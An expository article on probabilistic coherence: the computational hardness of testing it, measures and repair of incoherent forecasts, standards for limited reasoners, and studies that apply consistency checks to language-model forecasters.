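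Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. A unique game is a set of questions, each with several possible answers, and rules that link pairs of questions. Under each rule, an answer to either question leaves exactly one acceptable answer to the other. For yes-or-no questions, "these two answers differ" is such a rule. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible answers, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the rules can be satisfied at once from games in which hardly any can.

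*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an internal model produced this proof and a direct proof that beating the Goemans–Williamson ratio by any fixed amount is NP-hard. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who notes that such direct proofs bypass the conjecture. The limit for Max-Cut would therefore hold even without it.

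The consequence for testing beliefs is again an inference. Suppose a forecaster expects 84% of the linked pairs in a network to differ. This forecast is coherent exactly when some pattern makes at least 84% of them differ. Khot and colleagues' argument, which no longer depends on a conjecture, shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where 84% can differ from networks where at most 75% can. In the second kind of network, the bettor is sure to gain at least 0.09 per unit staked. So unless P equals NP, no fast test can accept every coherent forecast of this form and reject every one that is certain to lose at least 0.09 per unit staked.

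Forecasts near certainty are even harder to check. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that it is NP-hard to approximate, within any fixed factor, the smallest share of linked pairs that must agree. If a forecaster expects only a tiny share of the pairs to agree, a fast test can't always detect that the smallest possible share is ten times larger.

These results are about worst-case networks as the number of questions grows. They don't imply that the forecasts people actually collect are hard to test, and a hundred questions with low treewidth are still easy to test.

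## Repairing incoherent forecasts and judging limited reasoners

People who give probabilities for dozens of related events are almost always incoherent, and finding the nearest coherent set of probabilities is NP-hard in general. From about 2000, statisticians and computer scientists began to measure how incoherent a forecaster is and to repair forecasts a few questions at a time. Philosophers asked whether anyone should expect full coherence from a reasoner with limited time and computing power.

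### Degrees of incoherence

The arbitrage profit is the forecaster's sure loss divided by the total stake, which is one way to allow for the size of the bets. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divided the sure loss by the size of the bets and called the largest possible ratio the rate of incoherence. The size of a single bet can be its stake, the most the bettor could lose on it, or the most the forecaster could lose on it. For several bets, one can add up the sizes or count only the largest, which gives six measures in all.

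The choice can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. If one forecaster gives ten candidates 9% each and another gives 47% to each candidate in a two-way race, a bettor who buys one bet on each candidate is sure to gain 0.10 from the first forecaster and 0.06 from the second.

| Sure gain divided by | Ten at 9% | Two at 47% |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor's possible losses, added up | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| Forecaster's possible losses, added up | 0.011 | 0.057 |
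| Stakes, added up | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Largest stake | 0.100 | 0.060 |

The ten-candidate forecaster is more incoherent by the measures in the top and bottom rows of the table, and less incoherent by the two in between. A bettor with little cash would rather bet against this forecaster, since spending 0.90 guarantees a gain of 0.10. But each of its ten probabilities needs a correction of only one percentage point, while each of the two-candidate forecaster's probabilities needs a correction of three.

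Schervish and colleagues thought the measures based on stakes had the better mathematical properties. Suppose a forecaster gives an impossible event a probability of 1%. Dividing the guaranteed loss by the forecaster's possible loss gives a rate of 1, the same as for a forecast of 50%. Dividing by the bettor's possible loss gives an infinite rate for both forecasts, because a bettor who sells this bet can't lose. Dividing by the stake gives 0.01 for the 1% forecast and 0.50 for the 50% forecast. Schervish and colleagues had found no practical meaning for this measure, but it has one because it equals the largest necessary correction. One weakness is that a forecaster who makes the 9% mistake in two unrelated elections scores 0.01, the same as for one.

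Schervish and colleagues also applied their measures of incoherence to statistical practice. A statistician who always tests at the 5% level, however precise the data, acts as if the hypothesis had a probability of 0.76 when the measurement error is small and 0.67 when it is twice as large. An instrument's precision is not evidence about the hypothesis, so acting on both probabilities is incoherent. The rate of incoherence is 0.083 when measured relative to the forecaster's possible losses.

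### Moving to the nearest coherent list

Projection replaces an incoherent list of probabilities with the nearest coherent one, in ordinary distance.

**Theorem.** Projection lowers the Brier score of an incoherent list in every possible outcome.

Let p be the stated list, c the nearest coherent list, and v the list of 0s and 1s for any possible outcome. The proof of de Finetti's theorem showed that (c − p)·(v − c) ≥ 0, since otherwise a short step from c towards v would come closer to p. Expanding the square gives

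$$|p-v|^2=|p-c|^2+|c-v|^2+2\,(c-p)\cdot(v-c)\;\ge\;|p-c|^2+|c-v|^2.$$

The Brier score for n questions is |p − v|²/n, so it falls by at least |p − c|²/n whatever happens.

No other list guarantees a larger improvement. Since c is coherent, some joint distribution makes c the average of v. Under that distribution, switching from p to any list q improves the score by (|p − c|² − |q − c|²)/n on average, which is at most |p − c|²/n. The squared distance to coherence, divided by n, is therefore the largest improvement the forecaster could have guaranteed.

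If a judge gives A a probability of 0.95, B a probability of 0, and "A and B" a probability of 0.60, the nearest coherent probabilities are 0.95 for A and 0.30 for both B and "A and B".

| What happens | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.388 | 0.328 |
| Only A | 0.121 | 0.061 |
| Only B | 0.754 | 0.494 |
| Neither | 0.421 | 0.361 |

The proof uses only two facts about the coherent polytope: it contains every possible outcome, and it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of lists that pass a given collection of small tests has both properties. Every possible outcome passes every test. If two lists pass a test on k questions, any weighted average of them also passes, because the same weighted average of their joint distributions for those questions matches the averaged list. So moving to the nearest list that passes the small tests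 also lowers the Brier score in every outcome, even if that list is still incoherent.

Pairwise repair doesn't change forecasts that already pass the test for every pair, even if they are incoherent as a whole. This is true of the forecaster who gives three events a probability of 0.5 each and each pair a probability of 0.1 of both happening. Projecting these six probabilities onto the whole polytope of coherent forecasts would be guaranteed to reduce their mean squared error by at least 1/900.

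### Repairing one small group at a time

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed projection to combine the forecasts of a panel of experts. Averaging alone can give incoherent forecasts even when every expert is coherent, because the experts may answer different questions. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example in which three experts each answer two of three questions. The averages are 0.10 for an event q and 0.20 for "p and q", which can't both be right.

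Osherson and Vardi's program needed hours for a panel of reasonable size. The faster method of Predd and colleagues relies on the simplicity of the events that people actually judge, such as "this stock rises and that one doesn't":

1. Average the forecasts for each event, and give more weight to events that more experts judged.
2. Group each compound event with its two parts, and each event with its opposite, so that no group has more than three members.
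3. Replace the probabilities in one group with the nearest coherent ones and leave all other probabilities alone.
4. Do the same for the next group, and keep cycling through the groups.

One pass isn't enough, because the groups share events and repairing one group can make another fail the test. But no step can raise the Brier score in any outcome, so an analyst can stop at any point without making the forecasts worse. If the analyst keeps cycling through the groups, the list converges to one that passes the test for every group. For a panel, the guarantee applies to the experts' average score, so replacing an individual expert's forecasts with the panel's may make them less accurate.

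The final list may still be incoherent, and it may not be the nearest list that passes the local tests. Cycling is guaranteed to find the nearest one only when the regions are flat and have no edges. A variant called Dykstra's algorithm removes this limitation.

Predd and colleagues tested the method on five sets of human forecasts about stocks, economic indicators, two basketball games, and local house prices and pollution. Each person judged 10 simple events and 24 compound ones. The table gives average Brier scores for the original forecasts, each person's repaired forecasts, plain averages across the panel, and the repaired panel forecasts.

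| Subject | People | Original | Each person repaired | Plain average | Panel repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The theorem guarantees that repair improves the score, but not by how much. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. The original forecasts about stocks and housing scored worse than that, and they were still slightly worse after each person's answers were repaired. In every set except the stocks, plain averaging produced at least 70% of the panel's total improvement, so most of the benefit in those sets came from having many judges.

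Using small groups lost very little accuracy. On the stock forecasts, projecting each person's answers onto the full coherent polytope gave 0.272, against 0.273 for the small groups. Combining all 1,598 stock forecasts took about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer. Predd and colleagues also measured how much higher the forecasts were, on average, for events that happened than for events that didn't. The theorem doesn't cover this measure. Repairing each person's answers widened the gap in all five sets, but combining the panel narrowed it again in four of them.

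Incoherence can also show which experts to trust. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* describes a method that asks each forecaster extra related questions, repairs the answers and gives more weight to the more coherent forecasters. The paper reports improvements of up to 30% over a simple average.

### Which list is nearest

Other distances lead to different repairs. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers an expert who assigns a probability of 0.5 to a flu pandemic and 0.1 to no pandemic. Minimizing ordinary distance adds 0.2 to both, giving 0.7 and 0.3. Minimizing the generalized Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance from information theory, multiplies both by the same factor, giving about 0.83 and 0.17.

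The theorem doesn't cover the second repair, the common practice of rescaling probabilities until they add up to 1. If there is no pandemic, rescaling worsens the expert's Brier score from 0.53 to 0.69. An analyst who wants the theorem's guarantee has to choose a distance that matches the scoring rule.

Under many scoring rules, an incoherent list of probabilities can be repaired by replacing it with another list that is sure to score better. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probabilities they believe. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that, for a broad class of proper rules, such a replacement exists exactly when the original list is incoherent.

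### The faces of the coherent polytope

In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) use binary KL-divergence, another measure from information theory, and prove that projection guarantees a better score under this measure too. They also characterize the facets (flat outer faces) of the coherent polytope for any given set of events.

Each facet corresponds to an inequality that every coherent list satisfies and that the other facets' inequalities do not imply. If the polytope is solid, a list that satisfies all of these inequalities is coherent. If a list violates one of them, the coefficients of that inequality are the stakes of a Dutch book.

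Checking every facet is impractical because their number grows from 16 for three events and their pairs to 116,764 for six events and their fifteen pairs. A characterization helps a tester recognize a facet or explain a violation, but a linear program is still the better way to find a violation.

Hess and Levine suggest using projection to elicit language models' beliefs. A tester would ask a model about many related events and look for the joint distribution that best fits its answers. This is only a proposal, and their one experiment uses three-letter sequences. It's also unclear whether the result would count as the model's beliefs, because the repaired list can contain probabilities that the model never gave, and a different distance measure would produce different ones.

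### Standards for limited reasoners

Full coherence requires a reasoner to know every consequence of mathematics, which nobody does. For example, giving each digit a 10% probability seems sensible for someone who has to bet on the millionth digit of π without time to compute it. These probabilities are incoherent because arithmetic allows only one digit, so the only coherent probabilities are 1 for that digit and 0 for the others. A bettor who has computed the digit can pay 0.10 for a bet that is certain to pay 1.

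Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, trace the problem to the statistician Leonard Savage and propose rates of incoherence as a guide for people who are uncertain about logic and mathematics. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, instead limits the bettor's computing power. Its reasoner publishes prices for mathematical statements every day, and traders buy and sell at those prices while a separate process gradually proves more of the statements. A trader exploits the reasoner if, across all outcomes not yet ruled out, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it.

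"Efficiently computable" normally means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than a power of the number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this limit isn't crucial to the definition. Under the definition, a reasoner may assign 10% to each possible value of a distant digit of π as long as no fast method predicts the digits better.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. The program lists all the efficient traders, gives them limited budgets and combines them into one trading firm. Each day it chooses prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. If any trader could exploit these prices, its budgeted version could too, and so could the firm. Because the firm can't, the prices are safe from every trader on the list. The program is far too slow for practical use.

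The criterion applies only to the long run. If a reasoner satisfies it, replacing the first thousand days of prices with nonsense would change a trader's fortune by only a limited amount, so the reasoner would still satisfy it. No single batch of forecasts can violate the criterion, however incoherent the batch is, so a tester who has only a hundred answers needs another standard.

### Moving part of the way

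Glauber De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel offered such a standard in 2017 and 2018. They argued that a reasoner who can't become coherent still benefits from coming closer. Suppose a forecaster moves a fraction λ of the way from p to the nearest coherent list c. The algebra of the projection theorem then guarantees an improvement in the Brier score of at least

$$\frac{\lambda(2-\lambda)\,|p-c|^2}{n}$$

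in every outcome. Moving halfway secures three-quarters of the full guarantee. It also cuts the arbitrage profit at least in half, because every remaining correction towards c is half as large, and the same holds for any coherent list that keeps the largest correction as small as possible.

Let d be the coherent list that minimizes the largest correction from p. The midpoint of c and d is also coherent, and each correction from the forecaster's new list to that midpoint is half the corresponding correction from p to d.

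Finding c is the same hard problem as before, so a limited reasoner may not know in which direction to adjust its forecasts. Small-group repair is a practical substitute because each step that changes the forecasts brings them closer to every coherent list.

The argument covers only some ways of becoming less incoherent. A forecaster who moves towards a distant coherent list of probabilities also becomes less incoherent, but may lose accuracy. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, accepts most of Staffel's strategy but argues that it needs a small change to explain why less incoherent beliefs are better guides to action.

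Learning creates another difficulty, because standard Bayesian updating can make an incoherent reasoner more or less coherent depending on what the reasoner happens to observe (*Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, 2021). For example, suppose someone gives E a probability of 0.10, but gives "E and H" and "E and not-H" 0.06 each. The two parts exceed the whole by only 0.02. If E happens, updating divides both parts by 0.10, so H and not-H each get 0.6, and their sum exceeds 1 by 0.20. If E doesn't happen, and the person had given 0.45 to each of the two remaining combinations, updating divides these by 0.90, so H and not-H each get 0.5, which is coherent. It seems odd to call the person more rational in the second case when the only difference is luck.

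### Losses that a limited tester can't find

Harmful forecasts can also pass a standard that depends on the tester's power. The forecaster in the Higman–Sims example passes every test of size four. A company that trusts these forecasts might buy 1,100 contracts at a price of 1 each, one for each linked pair. Each contract returns 1 if exactly one event in the pair happens. The company would lose at least 350, even if nobody had discovered the contradiction or planned a Dutch book.

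The eigenvalue test would catch this forecaster, but unless P equals NP, no fast test can catch every large sure loss without also rejecting some coherent forecasts.

A defender of logical induction could answer that a trader doesn't need to prove that a loss is certain, because it can just bet against the forecaster. If the forecaster keeps making the same kind of mistake and the bets keep getting settled, the trader's gains will grow without limit, and the forecaster will fail the criterion. This answer works well for repeated mistakes, but not for a single large decision or for forecasts about events decades away.

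The tester's computing power matters when judging whether a reasoner could have done better, but it doesn't determine whether the forecasts are safe to use. The same forecasts could pass this year and fail next year because the tester bought a faster computer, even though acting on them would do the same harm in both years. For example, someone who hasn't computed the millionth digit of π can reasonably give each possible digit a 10% probability, but shouldn't offer bets at those odds to someone who can compute it on a laptop.

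## Consistency checks on language-model forecasts

In 2023 researchers began using small tests to look for mistakes in language models' forecasts, because they wanted a way to judge systems that may one day have more knowledge than the people judging them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, started with chess programs, which already play far better than any human. Even when nobody can say exactly how good a difficult position is for White, anyone who knows the rules can see that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change the game. A program that evaluates the two boards differently must be wrong about at least one.

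Large failures of this kind were rare in Leela Chess Zero, a leading program. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluations of the same position in different orientations differed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of 200,000 positions. A search that repeatedly altered positions to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many such cases as random sampling did.

### First results on forecasts

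Fluri and colleagues then put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They used four checks:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1.
- Rewording a question shouldn't change the forecast.
- Forecasts of records and running totals should move in only one direction over time. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't fall.
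- Conditional probabilities should satisfy Bayes' rule, P(A given B) P(B) = P(B given A) P(A).

They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which they told GPT-4 to write the opposite question first and answer both together.

| Strong violations | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
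|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness in the models' answers explains only a small part of this inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times, large differences between the answers were less than a fifth as common as when they reworded it.

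GPT-4 did better on every check, but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this to suggest that more complicated checks may keep revealing errors as models improve. They may be right, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast. A negation error counts as a strong violation only if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by more than 0.20. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

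The second experiment tested whether a model that improves on one check also improves on others. This matters because a tester can only use a finite number of checks. The instruction nearly eliminated strong negation errors but did not improve the model's performance on the other two checks. There were five more failures among 104 reworded questions and five more among 51 sets of Bayes questions, which is only weak evidence that performance on these checks got worse.

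### Hedging towards 50%

Inconsistent answers can have a pattern. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrowed a method from psychology, where researchers combine a person's separate judgments into sums that should equal zero. Two of these sums are

$$Z_1=P(A)+P(B)-P(AB)-P(A\text{ or }B),$$

$$Z_3=P(A)+P(B\text{ but not }A)-P(A\text{ or }B).$$

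Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, and the rest were mostly political and economic, such as Britain and Greece leaving the EU. The models made the same errors people make. Sums with as many plus signs as minus signs, like Z₁, came out near zero on average. Sums with one extra plus sign, like Z₃, came out too high, and sums with two extra plus signs were off by about twice as much. The larger model in each family produced sums closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

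One explanation is that people and models hedge. Suppose a forecaster's underlying probabilities θ are coherent, but each stated probability is pulled towards 50%:

$$\text{stated probability}=(1-2d)\,\theta+d,$$

where d is between 0 and 0.5. Each term then adds or subtracts an extra d. In Z₁ the four extras cancel, while in Z₃ one is left over. This is the average prediction of the Bayesian Sampler, a theory in which people imagine a few cases and combine what they find with a prior belief centered on 50%. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits the models' answers about equally well.

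The hedging formula also shows that a check's power to detect errors depends on its form. At d = 0.5, every answer is 50%, but Z₁ is still zero.

### Ten checks

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) is the most thorough work of this period. It uses ten checks, each involving two to four questions.

| Check | Questions | Condition |
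|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2 | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | 2 | P(A) = P(A reworded) |
| Consequence | 2 | P(A) ≤ P(B), where A implies B |
| And | 3 | max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(AB) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) |
| Or | 3 | max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)) |
| But | 3 | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Cond | 3 | P(A) P(B given A) = P(AB) |
| AndOr | 4 | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(AB) |
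| CondCond | 4 | P(A) P(B given A) P(C given AB) = P(ABC) |
| ExpEvidence | 4 | P(A) = P(A given B) P(B) + P(A given not B) (1 − P(B)) |

The And condition is the Fréchet bounds, AndOr requires Z₁ to be zero, and But requires Z₃ to be zero. For nine of the conditions, any probabilities that satisfy the condition are coherent by themselves. AndOr is the exception, because incoherent probabilities can satisfy it. If a forecaster gives A and B 0.5 each, "A or B" 0.3 and "A and B" 0.7, the equation holds, but "A and B" can't be more probable than A.

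Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. They generated another 1,000 from news articles published in July and August 2024, and 900 about events up to 2028. News articles mostly report things that happened, so a model also wrote variants in which the answer was more often no, for instance by replacing Tesla in China with Ford in the United States. Another model with internet access looked up the outcomes of the news questions and was wrong less than 5% of the time.

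GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then combined these into groups of related questions. For checks on two or more separate events, a model rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and Paleka and colleagues kept the best 200. This avoided questions about unrelated events, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40%. Another model call rejected groups with faulty logic. For example, "at least half of the world's people will live in Asia by 2050" doesn't strictly imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion people", because nobody knows the world's population in 2050. The forecaster then answered each question separately.

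This verification matters because a perfectly coherent forecaster can fail the check if the "opposite" of a question isn't quite its opposite. Language models did most of the verifying, so some of the recorded failures may come from errors in the questions.

### Scoring a violation

Fluri and colleagues used a different formula for each check, which made the scores hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues replaced those formulas with two general measures.

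The arbitrage metric treats each stated probability Fᵢ as the opening price in a market whose price moves as people trade. A trader who moves the price to pᵢ gains log pᵢ − log Fᵢ if the event happens and log(1 − pᵢ) − log(1 − Fᵢ) if it doesn't. A bet on a conditional question is void if the condition fails. The metric is the largest total gain that the trader can guarantee:

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{\text{worlds}}\;\sum_i \text{gain}_i .$$

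This differs from the arbitrage profit that Andrews and Sarkar use, which they keep finite by limiting the stake. Here the gain stays finite because the price moves against the trader.

For two wordings of one question the calculation is short. Suppose the forecaster gives them 0.7 and 0.4. The trader moves both to the same price p, chosen so that the total gain is the same whether or not the event happens. That p has the average of the two forecasts' log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability x are log(x/(1 − x)). Here p is 0.555, and the sure gain is

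$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{0.7\times0.4}+\sqrt{0.3\times0.6}\right)\approx 0.095 .$$

The negation check applies the same formula to the probability of A and 1 minus the probability of "not A". A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 scores about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a group as failing any check if it scores 0.01 or more. They compare this threshold to giving the Democrats and Republicans a combined 110% chance of winning a presidential election.

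The logarithm in the arbitrage metric gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For example, if a forecaster gives a statement and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, or 0.89 and 0.01, the total is off from 1 by 0.10. Both pairs allow an arbitrage profit of 0.05 per unit staked, but the second scores 0.057 on the metric, more than five times as much as the first. This seems sensible, because disagreement between estimates of 11% and 1% for the risk of a disaster is a bigger problem than disagreement between 50% and 40%.

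The frequentist metric asks whether sampling noise could explain a violation. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event happens. The metric divides the size of the violation by the spread that such a forecaster's noise would produce. For negation it is

$$\frac{|F(A)+F(\text{not }A)-1|}{\sqrt{F(A)(1-F(A))+F(\text{not }A)(1-F(\text{not }A))+0.001}} .$$

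A group fails above 0.129, the threshold that corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence interval. This is nearly the same as the other threshold, since the pair 0.5 and 0.59 just passes while the pair 0.5 and 0.6 fails.

### Do consistent forecasters predict better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, some both with and without written reasoning, and compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

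| Check | Platforms, frequentist | News, frequentist | Platforms, arbitrage | News, arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| But | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Paraphrase | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
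| Negation | 0.67 | −0.13 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| AndOr | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Or | 0.24 | −0.31 | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Cond and CondCond did well throughout. Negation, the most familiar check of all, pointed the wrong way on the news questions, as did Or.

Models that are better at one task tend to be better at others, so some correlation between consistency and forecasting accuracy is unsurprising. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The correlations were 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly with the Brier scores in all four cases, although the difference was small with the arbitrage metric. Consistency may therefore indicate something about forecasting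 skill beyond general ability, but the results are too close to be sure.

The sample was also small, and Paleka and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold for future models. They plotted only 14 forecasters for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions, after leaving out any that scored worse than always guessing 50%. With 12 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. These forecasters weren't independent, as several used the same model with different prompts. The correlation of 0.85 is more certain, with an interval from about 0.6 to 0.95.

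Hedging may explain why some checks correlate more strongly with Brier scores than others. Answering 50% to everything violates only three of the ten conditions (But, Cond and CondCond). On the news questions, these three had correlations between 0.63 and 0.77, while the other seven averaged 0.03 under the arbitrage metric and 0.13 under the frequentist one. A forecaster who hedges too much tends to get a poor Brier score and fail these three checks. The pattern is weaker on the platform questions, and with so few forecasters it could be a coincidence.

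### Failure rates in 2024

The next table gives the share of groups that failed, as measured by the arbitrage threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, and GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before answering. Both models are now more than two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Check | o1-mini, platforms | o1-mini, news | GPT-4o, events to 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
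| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 66% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 46% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 65% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 35% |

The checks with inequalities had the lowest failure rates in most cases, partly because an inequality allows a range of answers, while an equation allows only small rounding differences.

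The last column comes from a benchmark of 3,000 groups of questions, 300 for each check, about events up to the start of 2028. Nobody can grade these forecasts for accuracy yet, but a full run takes only 9,000 answers and gives a consistency score the same day. A model also can't memorize the right answers from its training data, because none exist yet. It could still learn to give consistent answers to these questions, so Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping part of any future version secret.

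### Repairing forecasts one question at a time

Computing the arbitrage metric also produces a repaired set of probabilities, which are the prices the trader moves the market to. Paleka and colleagues used this to build a system called ArbitrageForecaster. To forecast a question, it generates related questions, asks a base model the original and related questions, repairs the answers as a group, and keeps the repaired answer to the original.

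The repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent, even on the check that the system repairs. Suppose the base model gives a question 0.5, a rewording 0.6, and a rewording of that rewording 0.7. To answer the original question, the system reconciles 0.5 with 0.6 and gets about 0.55. To answer the first rewording, it reconciles 0.6 with 0.7 and gets about 0.65. These two answers still differ by about 0.10 because each repair used a different pair.

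Applying the system to its own output reduces the gap if the chain of rewordings eventually settles, but the cost grows quickly. Using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and each further layer multiplies that by 49. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, Paleka and colleagues estimated $0.02 per question for one layer and $2,500 for four, so they tried only a few combinations. The table shows average arbitrage scores on the news questions after four rounds of repair. Lower scores are better.

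| Repaired check | Negation | Paraphrase | Cond | All ten | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Repair improved results on the checks it targeted, but it did not reliably improve results on other checks or accuracy. Repairing negation cut negation errors by almost 90%, but it also doubled the Cond score and made the forecasts less accurate. The share of And groups that failed rose from 20% to 65%.

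This is compatible with the projection theorem, which guarantees a better Brier score only for the whole list, because ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one forecast from each list. If a model gives an event 0.90 and its opposite 0.30, the repair (which uses log-odds instead of ordinary distance) gives 0.82 and 0.18. If the event happens, the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens, but the system keeps only the first.

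ExpEvidence was the most encouraging case, since repairing it lowered the average score on all ten checks and improved the Brier score by about 6%. However, these gains may come from averaging rather than from enforcing logical consistency, because each round brings in the model's answers to several more questions, and averaging many noisy answers usually helps by itself. Paleka and colleagues didn't test plain averaging with the same number of model calls.

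### Newer models

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) reran the ten checks on the 2028 benchmark. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to forecast news events, and rewarded it for accuracy and calibration, not for consistency. Its average arbitrage score fell from 0.031 to 0.026, and its frequentist score from 0.172 to 0.165. Violations fell by 75% on the arbitrage metric, but negation violations rose by 46%. These results modestly support a link between accuracy and consistency, though negation consistency moved in the opposite direction to accuracy, as it did in the earlier results. Comparing one model before and after training can't show whether the correlation across forecasters still holds.

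The evidence on larger models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, found that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that two of seven frontier models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. It also found that, within every model, answers with large inconsistencies tended to be inaccurate.

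*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, reports large consistency errors in GPT-5.1, even though the model could search the news. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite had a mean squared error of 0.047, which corresponds to their sum missing 1 by about 22 percentage points. The way the forecasts were elicited could explain some of the disagreement between studies. Yuan and colleagues' system answered each question independently, whereas a model that sees all the outcomes of a market at once can more easily make their probabilities add up to 1.

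Yuan and colleagues also compared ways of repairing the forecasts, and found that the most consistent forecasts were not the most accurate. Projection removed every violation of the relations they tested and improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Averaging ten runs of the same question removed only about half of the violations but improved the Brier score by 6.6%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts removed every violation but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. A model that they trained for the purpose was more accurate than any of these methods.

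### How much the checks can prove

There is still a good case for small checks. Each takes a few model calls and doesn't require knowing the outcome, so a tester can apply them to forecasts about 2028 or 2050. When the questions are sound, a failure proves that at least one answer is wrong. Paleka and colleagues accept that a bad forecaster could pass any single check, but they expect it to be difficult to pass many different ones without a consistent model of the world.

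Their example of a bad forecaster answers 50% to every question. They point out that it passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. By their formulas, it also passes Consequence, And, Or and AndOr, so it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails But because 0.5 does not equal 0.5 + 0.5, and Cond and CondCond because 0.5 does not equal 0.5 × 0.5 or 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, respectively.

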